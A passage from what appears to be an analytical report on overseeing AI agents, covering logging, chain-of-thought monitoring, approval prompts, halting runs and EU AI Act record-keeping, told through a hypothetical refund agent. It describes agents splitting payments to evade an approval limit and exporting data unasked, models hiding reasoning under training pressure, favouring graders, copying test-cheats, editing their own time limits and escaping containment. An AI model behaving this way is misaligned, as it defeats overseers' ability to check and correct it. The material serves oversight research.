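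The agent's developer or operator may instead change what the record contains while the agent behaves as before. The shop could halve the refusals in its log by recording only half of them. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user complains that Google replaced the detailed reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries and left the original available only in encrypted form. The user suspects that Google wanted to stop competitors from learning from the original text. Customers who used that text to supervise their agents would also have lost the ability to read it.

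An overseer who notices fewer refusals in the log needs to know why, because each cause needs a different repair. A developer can correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Less predictable checks may help against an agent that adapts during a session. If someone has stopped logging refusals, that logging has to resume.

### When every payment passes

Calls 11 and 12 both satisfy the shop's $200 rule, but together they defeat its purpose of having a manager look at any large refund. An agent that is allowed to split payments can refund any amount this way. A $5,000 refund would take 25 payments of $200, and every one would pass.

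Scoring the agent by its log could make this worse. Suppose the shop rates agents by the share of their calls that succeed:

| What the agent does about the ninth customer | Calls | Successful calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests $320, then leaves the case for a manager | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Requests $320, then splits the payment | 14 | 13 | 93% |
| Splits the payment from the start | 13 | 13 | 100% |

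The agent that follows the rule gets the lowest score. The highest goes to the agent that never asks for the full amount.

A program that adds up each customer's refunds can detect a refund split into smaller payments only within the period and accounts it covers. If it starts a new total each day, an agent can avoid detection by paying half on Monday and half on Tuesday.

### What written reasoning adds

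The agent's written reasoning can show its intent in splitting the refund, its suspicion that the session is a test, and options it considered and abandoned, such as asking the manager. None of these appears in the tool calls.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-4o could effectively catch reward hacking by reading the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

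However, a model produces its reasoning in the same way as any other text, and that reasoning may leave out whatever determined the action. If a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, a monitor can read them, but if it can solve the problem without them, it may write something else or nothing relevant. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a commentary on Anthropic's April 2026 report about that model, describes such a case. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and the translation included "the grader likely checks Open XML restrictions", but the written reasoning didn't mention this. The translation tools can be wrong, so this evidence is only suggestive.

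An overseer should therefore treat a written plan to get round the manager as good evidence of intent, but reasoning without one as only weak evidence that there was no such plan.

### Penalising the reasoning

If reasoning reveals bad intent, an obvious next step is to penalise it during training. Suppose the refund agent's developer gives it 1 point for closing a complaint within the session, and deducts 2 points if a monitor finds a plan to evade the limit in its reasoning:

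| What the agent does about the ninth customer | Complaint closed | Plan in the reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a manager | No | No | 0 |
| Splits the payment and writes why | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Splits the payment and doesn't write why | Yes | No | 1 |

The penalty makes waiting better for the agent than splitting payments openly, but splitting them silently is better still. If the agent almost never splits payments silently at first, a little training may move it towards waiting, but more training gives it more chances to discover silent splitting.

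In OpenAI's 2025 work, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when training was light. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent, as summarised in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

Google later found a similar effect in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from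 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what a monitor would have made of this, suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from an initial 100:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts, including about four times as many that it did not openly discuss. Yet an overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, and one who counted openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a small one.

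Google also looked at a comparable run after it had stopped exposing the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause. This is some of the best support for the prediction that behaviour changes once someone scores the record, although it comes from one small run with one comparison. The penalised model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have been useful.

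Training may make a model's reasoning less honest even when it doesn't penalize the reasoning directly. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalizing only a model's final actions still led it to conceal reward hacking in its reasoning, and the concealment carried over to new tasks. A likely explanation is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that discourages some kinds of answer can also discourage the thoughts that usually come before them.

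### Accidental grading in released models

Like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have graded reasoning by mistake. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the written reasoning (CoT, for chain of thought) in part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has a policy against this, and found the errors only when it built an automated system to look for them. At Anthropic, an error that went unnoticed for a long time let about 8% of the reasoning reach the reward function in the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

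OpenAI found no clear sign that its models had become harder to monitor. This is the best evidence against assuming that any grading of reasoning ruins it for monitoring. The graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning, and a standard measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant as a check, and the measure did not change.

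Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft before publication and mostly agreed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation is that the tests could miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected graders scored, and that they marked it down only for those. The affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would have applied to

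1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) The model might learn from those few cases to stop mentioning such wishes, while its reasoning on everything else stayed the same and so did its score on the standard measure.

Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on the scale of the training, which OpenAI keeps confidential. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tracked did not change. But Redwood Research points out that a rarely expressed thought may respond to training differently from a common habit such as sounding confident. It estimates about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such a thought.

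### Is reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several kinds of test for it, including one based on interventions. In the shop example, a researcher might run the refund task with and without a note that the manager is on holiday. If the note makes the agent split payments more often, a monitor should be able to tell this from the agent's reasoning. If it can't, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision.

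Recent results are mostly discouraging. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK institute that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

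Models may also become harder to monitor for reasons other than training on records. Guan and colleagues warn that changes in data sources, or simply building larger systems, may have this effect. Developers' design choices may also matter. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the sequential thinking that most reasoning models use. Any reasoning a model doesn't write down will be missing from its transcript, regardless of what the grader rewards.

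Other research is more encouraging. To hide something from a monitor on purpose, a model has to control what it writes while it thinks. When OpenAI tested several leading models, they had surprisingly little of this ability. Larger models had somewhat more, but control fell quickly with further training after pretraining and with longer thinking. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) goes further and argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for that.

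These results don't fully contradict the discouraging ones, because a model that is poor at hiding its reasoning when asked may still learn through training to leave certain remarks out. Cheng notes, however, that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

### Models that side with the grader

Besides learning particular tricks, a model might learn to seek its grader's approval in general. This is hard to detect from the model's behavior, because a model that seeks approval will often act the same way as one that tries to help its user.

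Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by setting the grader against somebody else. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders that reward a certain style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

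grader gap = share using the style when the grader prefers it − share using it when the developer prefers it

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains that the two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might adopt the style on the assumption that the user liked it too.

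The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, even against the explicit wishes of users or developers. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly close to zero across versions. In one test, a late version was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray piece of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4.

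Whether the model behaved honestly also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so in the late version than in the early one. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a forbidden tool, and then found that it couldn't finish without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. When the researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or the developer, the models mostly favoured the intended one. But the o3 result comes from a single run without safety training, so it doesn't show how far any released model favours its grader.

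The result matters to overseers because a model like this can do well on a safety test simply by recognising what the test rewards. In the shop, such a model would refer large refunds to the manager when it predicted that someone was adding up the totals, and split them when it predicted that a program was checking one payment at a time. Penalising it for the splits that the shop caught might only make it better at predicting what the shop checks.

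### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents increasingly read one another's records, and this can spread gaming without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised them, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' programs. In most conditions, the file labelled each program "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

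Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison exaggerates the effect if some problems were easier to cheat on, because teams working on those problems would produce more cheats at every stage. Vaid therefore also placed a chosen number of accepted cheats in the record:

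| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat was therefore enough to change most agents' behaviour, seemingly in part because they read the label as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Some agents cited the acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for doing the same. The record also showed a method that worked, which had a separate effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

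A sentence about how the record would be judged also affected how many agents cheated. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who worked in a team with an empty record and were not told this, four cheated. The two groups differed in more than the sentence, but the low cheating rate among agents working alone in the first experiment suggests that the sentence mattered more than the team.

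The effect of an honest agent's warning depended on where it appeared and how the record labelled the cheat. A warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record didn't label the cheat. When the record labelled it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. An honest agent's note in the record itself made almost no difference.

Claude Opus 5.5, the most important exception, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which a Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. When agents got a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. The habit carried over less when a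 fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, with 39% cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These experiments are a severe test because honest work could never pass. The refund agent at call 10 faced a milder version of this problem, since it could not complete its task without a manager. If the shop let its agents consult past sessions, the next agent to be refused would find two payments of $160 marked as successful. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The shop could similarly check each session against the register of approvals before other agents can read it. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

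### Should overseers keep records out of the reward?

Keeping written reasoning out of the reward can reinforce bad behaviour that the reasoning reveals. Suppose a monitor finds that the refund agent plans to evade the limit in 5% of its training sessions. If the developer leaves the scores for those sessions unchanged, the reasoning remains useful as a warning, but the agent gets full reward for every split refund, and training makes splitting more likely.

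The developer can avoid much of this by using the reasoning to find the loophole and then changing how the task is scored. In the earlier example, the agent got 1 point for closing a complaint. The developer could deduct 2 points whenever a customer receives more than $200 without an entry in the manager's register, and leave the reasoning out of the score. Splitting then scores −1 and waiting scores 0, whatever the agent writes in its reasoning, so it gains nothing by hiding its plan. The agent also can't write in the register that the score depends on.

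This works for refunds because someone can check the payments. For other tasks, the reasoning is often the only evidence. If an agent did a poor security review because it expected nobody to look closely, its files might look much like those of an agent that did its best. A developer who finds a remark in the reasoning that nobody will look closely could give the task to another agent, or discard the session and train on others. But discarding sessions because of their reasoning also puts some pressure on the reasoning, since the sessions left for training include those where the agent was careless without saying so. Training ten versions of an agent and releasing the one with the fewest flags also creates this pressure, though far less than scoring millions of attempts does.

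Another possibility is to reward legibility itself. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write solutions to school math problems that a weaker model could check. They also trained it to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker, and kept retraining the checker to catch them. People with limited time then found the honest solutions easier to check, but the model got fewer answers right than one trained only for correctness. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, the reward depended on correct answers as well as on convincing the checker, and the checker was trained to catch deception. It's not clear how to do the same for agents, because nobody has an answer key for what the manager would have wanted. OpenAI has since put much of its effort into measuring how readable its models' reasoning remains, which leaves the loss of accuracy unresolved.

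The evidence so far supports the advice to keep written reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI's checks suggest that accidentally exposing a small amount of reasoning to the reward is not a disaster. Even a company that follows the advice perfectly may lose readable reasoning to other causes, which is why Redwood Research warns against focusing too heavily on this one.

The advice doesn't apply to every record. Developers have to reward something, and a score based on payments, files and approvals is harder to satisfy with words alone. But an agent can learn to fit those records too, as the split refund shows. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished agent. If the agent does well on the scored checks but badly on the others, it has probably learned to pass the scored checks rather than to do the job.

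## When does a record let an overseer stop or undo an action?

A check can detect every split refund but run too late to prevent any of them. Once an action is final, its record can only help someone repair the damage, assign responsibility or change the rules for next time.

### What public documents describe

*When Agents Act Unwatched*, the review of 63 public documents mentioned earlier, covers 46 research papers and 17 other sources. Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo, who wrote it, judged how clearly each document described certain functions, including these six:

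| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent acts on other software) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

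The standard for "clear" was strict. A checkpoint had to come before a consequential action, so a general promise of human review counted as partial. Asking a model to check its own work did not automatically count as independent validation. Retrying a failed task did not count as recovery, because a second attempt may leave the first one's effects in place or make them worse.

The gap is much smaller if partial descriptions count, since 60 documents then describe traces, 46 describe checkpoints and 40 describe recovery. Most of the documents therefore mention these controls, but few explain when the review happens, what evidence the checker receives or which effects someone can undo.

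The audit covers only what is public, so it could miss an excellent company procedure for reversing refunds. There is also little reason to describe a complaints desk in a paper about an agent's abilities. The pattern was the same among the 17 sources that weren't research papers: nine clearly described traces and one clearly described checkpoints. But that is a small group. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that were rich in technical detail, and only one person did the main coding.

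### The refund session in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, from the permission for it to a complaint about it. The refund session contains two actions worth following, which affect different people.

| Stage | The manager and the split refund | A customer and the exported list |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: who authorised what? | The shop allowed refunds of up to $200 without approval | Nobody asked for the export |
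| Action: which step had the consequence? | Calls 11 and 12 | Call 13 |
| Trace: what evidence connects the request to the effect? | The log, if it includes amounts | The same log, which the customer can't see |
| Checkpoint: where could someone have stopped it? | At call 10, but not at calls 11 and 12 | Nowhere |
| Validation: who checked it independently? | Nobody compared the total with the rule | Nobody |
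| Recovery: what can the shop repair? | It can ask for the money back | It can delete the file, but not any copies |
| Contestation: who can object, and to whom? | The manager can raise it inside the shop | The customer doesn't know there is anything to object to |

For the manager, the chain fails at the checkpoint, which applied only to single requests and which the agent bypassed. For the customer, it fails at the trace, because only the shop's staff can open the system that holds the evidence. More detailed logging would not fix either problem.

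The customer doesn't need the full trace, which would expose the other eight customers' details. Shi and DiFranzo think an affected person may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the organisation claims for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. They suggest giving each action an identifier that the person can quote in a complaint. The shop could email one to the nine customers, whether or not the law requires it to.

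### Approval before the action

The most direct way to let an overseer stop an action is to make the action wait until a person has read the record of it. How well this works depends on what the person sees. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some give no context at all, so the user has to guess.

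*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

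A prompt can be perfectly clear about one action and still mislead. "Refund $160 to customer C-309" is within the shop's rules. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about this kind of case, in which each step is allowed but the combination isn't. It compares four approval screens, which might look like this at call 12:

| Screen | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
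| Conventional | The agent wants to issue a refund |
| With the action's details | The amount, $160, and the customer, C-309 |
| With a log in time order | The details, the $200 rule and a list of the earlier calls |
| Organised by consequence | The same facts, linked: this payment would bring C-309's total to $320, the amount the shop refused at call 10 |

The third and fourth screens contain the same facts, but a manager using the third would have to pick out the two relevant entries from 11. The fourth picks them out for the manager, but only if its designer realised in advance that totals per customer matter.

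Some products ask for approval of a plan instead of every step. This means fewer interruptions, but a manager who approved "find the double charges, refund them and email the customers" would not have seen any mention of the split or the export. To catch those steps, the software would have to stop the agent whenever it departed from the plan.

A refusal should also affect what the agent may do next. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. After call 10, the shop's software could have suspended all refunds to the ninth customer until a manager replied.

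### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and the company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness.

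Tests with known dangerous commands are better evidence. Hyrax, a software company's blog, reports on one that Anthropic ran. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the shop's manager had to approve every tool call in sessions like the refund session, the fiftieth prompt would come during the fourth session.

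Anthropic built the classifier and sells the product, so an outside replication would be valuable. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through. A fair comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that a person clicking through prompts looks like a poor main safeguard, at least for commands of this kind.

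Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and easier to understand, though a rejection may also just be a request for changes. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have switched from one form of oversight to another rather than given it up.

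Replacing the person with a classifier can hide from users how actions are reviewed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review whose workings they can't see.

Fewer and better-placed prompts seem the most promising compromise. Shi and DiFranzo recommend focusing attention on actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should show the user whether the action is recoverable. In the refund session, the shop could cut the prompts from 14 to two by asking a manager only about any customer whose total would pass $200 and any export that nobody had requested.

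### Halting a run

An overseer can also let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system goes down. By contrast, a logging fault in AgentTrace, the logging package described earlier, never blocks the agent. OpenAI's choice is safer, but a fault in the halting system can stop legitimate work.

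The 35 seconds start only when somebody, or some program, has decided to halt the job. A halt prevents harm if

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the effect is final

Noticing a problem and deciding to halt an agent usually take much longer than halting it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. Calls 11 and 12 of the refund session started three seconds apart. At that pace, an agent makes about 11 more calls in 35 seconds and 600 in half an hour. Even if a monitor had ordered a halt the moment call 11 began, the agent could have finished the session before the halt took effect.

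An adequate record, even one a person has seen, may not lead to a prompt stop if the connection between the alert and the off switch fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of a research model breaking its restrictions, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions.

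Companies that use OpenAI's models in their own agents get a more limited version. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions separately from the run itself, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Whether it can stop the agent depends on how the developer's software connects:

- If the connection preserves the conversation in one of three supported ways, the monitor can block further steps.
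- Other requests through the same interface can produce an alert but no automatic stop.
- Requests through a different interface, Chat Completions, get no monitoring of this kind.

The alert includes a field for whether OpenAI paused the request. A value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block. It doesn't confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions, so a shop that sees "true" can't assume that a payment didn't go through. The developer has to check the agent's tool records to find out.

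It may be easier to delay an action's effects than to speed up the halt. Suppose the shop held every refund for an hour before releasing the money. In the September incident, the alert and the acknowledgement together took at most 18 minutes. If someone had then decided to halt the model, and the 35-second halt had worked, the whole process would have taken less than 19 minutes. The shop would also have to cancel the waiting payments, because halting the model's output leaves them in the queue. Customers would wait longer for their money, and the manager would still have to notice the problem. For the export, the software could write the file to a private folder and release it to other staff later.

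### Review afterwards and rollback

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh find that researchers and companies rely mainly on reviewing agents' work after it is done. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds, then average those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was within the permitted error.

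The team discovered this only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer. The agent would have passed if it had been scored on its final output, just as the refund agent would have passed a check of the customers' accounts. The late review was still useful because the laboratory could discard the result and run the analysis again, but a shop can't rerun a refund in the same way.

What an overseer can repair after a review depends on the kind of effect the action had. A program can restore a changed file from a snapshot, but that won't retract an email that described the change. The organisation may recover money if the recipient cooperates. For a non-refundable ticket or a cancelled booking, it may only be able to offer compensation. Shi and DiFranzo advise companies to sort actions by how they can be repaired before delegating them, and to require more evidence and independent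 review for those that are hardest to repair. By that rule, the shop should worry more about call 13 than about calls 11 and 12, because it knows who received the $320 but may not know who copied the list.

### Responsibility without power

Someone with a log and a stop button may still be unable to oversee an agent. Passi and Singh name four things the person needs: knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, a sufficient view of its actions, control over its permissions and direction, and the ability to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene but neglected the knowledge and observation that make intervention useful. For example, when OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could approve actions and interrupt, but users also have to know when to interrupt.

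Overseers also have less control than it seems when an agent can change the limits set on it. Passi and Singh describe a research agent from the company Sakana AI that had a time limit for its experiments. When some ran too long, the agent tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

If a company assigns oversight without these conditions, the overseer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others did more to cause. At the shop, this could be a clerk whose job description includes "supervising the refund agent" but who can't suspend its access to the payment system. The complete log would then make it easy to prove that the clerk could have seen the split refund.

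Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or reject its output, and give those people the time and training to do so. Their fieldwork supports the claim that agents' methods are hard to check, even for experts. It is weaker evidence about blame, because the scientists tested agents under conditions they chose and didn't have to answer to an employer for an agent's mistakes.

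### Can a log take the place of accountability?

Shi and DiFranzo argue that a company that records everything can appear to be in control while the work of finding and proving errors passes to users and customers, often after it is too late to stop the action. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A log can serve as evidence for such a forum but can't replace it. More logging may also do harm, because it exposes more about workers and customers without giving them any way to object.

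The opposing view is that no one can be held accountable without a log, which is why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have one. A customer's right to complain about the export would be useless if the shop could not confirm that the export happened.

A payment system can block a refund without recording the block. But accountability still depends on a record, because without one, a customer whose refund the system wrongly blocked would have trouble showing what had happened.

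Shi and DiFranzo accept that logs are necessary, so the disagreement is over whether logs displace other controls. The audit can't settle this because it shows only that public documents describe traces more clearly than checkpoints or remedies, not that any company built a log in place of a remedy. Finding companies that cut back on approvals, staff or complaint procedures after improving their logging would be evidence of displacement.

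## What do laws and standard reports let outsiders see?

The law largely determines whether anyone outside the shop can read the refund agent's log. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The article doesn't set a standard form for most of those records.

### What the EU requires

Article 12 requires that the logs help people identify situations in which the system could present a risk or has changed substantially. The logs must also help the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) follow its performance after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using it, here the shop) monitor its operation.

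The article gives specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. At a minimum, the log of such a system must include:

- the start and end of each period of use
- the database that the system searched
- the input, such as a face image, that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The names of those people serve as an approval field, which OpenTelemetry's standard fields lack. Article 12 doesn't require the same record for a payment or a deleted file. The required minimum also covers only inputs that produced a match. This leaves most passers-by out of the log, but an auditor couldn't use it to count the people the system failed to recognise.

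Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the shop rented its agent and the transcripts were on the vendor's servers, the shop would have to keep only the logs it had itself. Article 21 allows a national authority to obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request, but it gives no access to journalists, researchers or customers.

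These rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on whether it acts alone. An agent that ranks job applicants, marks exams, decides who gets a loan or helps run a power grid would normally qualify. Some systems in these fields are exempt because they do only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are not. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the shop also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, since that involves judging their creditworthiness.

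### Two unfinished logging standards

Companies will look to technical standards for the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

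Two draft standards cover logging. The international ISO/IEC 24970 applies to AI systems in general, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects logging to Article 12. As of June, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). Neither appears to be finished, since Luxembourg's standards portal still listed both as under development in July (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

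CEN, one of those bodies, expects to publish the European logging standard on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 two weeks later. That would leave about six months before the first legal deadline, and the Commission must also complete its review in that time.

Outsiders also struggle to follow how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a November request that the Commission make this process more transparent. Anyone who wants to read either logging draft in full has to buy it.

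CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, makes risk the main basis for choosing what to log. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, and state what the system does if the log runs out of memory. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Possible triggers for an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, user requests and human interventions.

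CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider decides how much traceability its system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it, which may take longer than six months.

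Both drafts leave the choice of which events to record mostly to the provider, which fits the prediction that records show what their designers needed. But the provider must justify the choice in writing, which helps because an authority can challenge a written criterion more easily than an engineer's unrecorded habit.

### The refund session in a compliant log

Suppose the Act did apply to the refund agent. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's guide to the drafts, lists the details that a log must capture when something fails. They include the error message, any retries or fallback methods, and any escalation to a person. With that list and the European draft's definitions, a compliant log might treat the session like this:

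| Fact about the session | Would the log contain it? |
|---|---|
| The refusal at call 10 | Yes, if the provider classes a refusal as an error |
| The payments at calls 11 and 12 | Probably, as two successful requests |
| The connection between the refusal and the payments | Only if the software treats the payments as a fallback |
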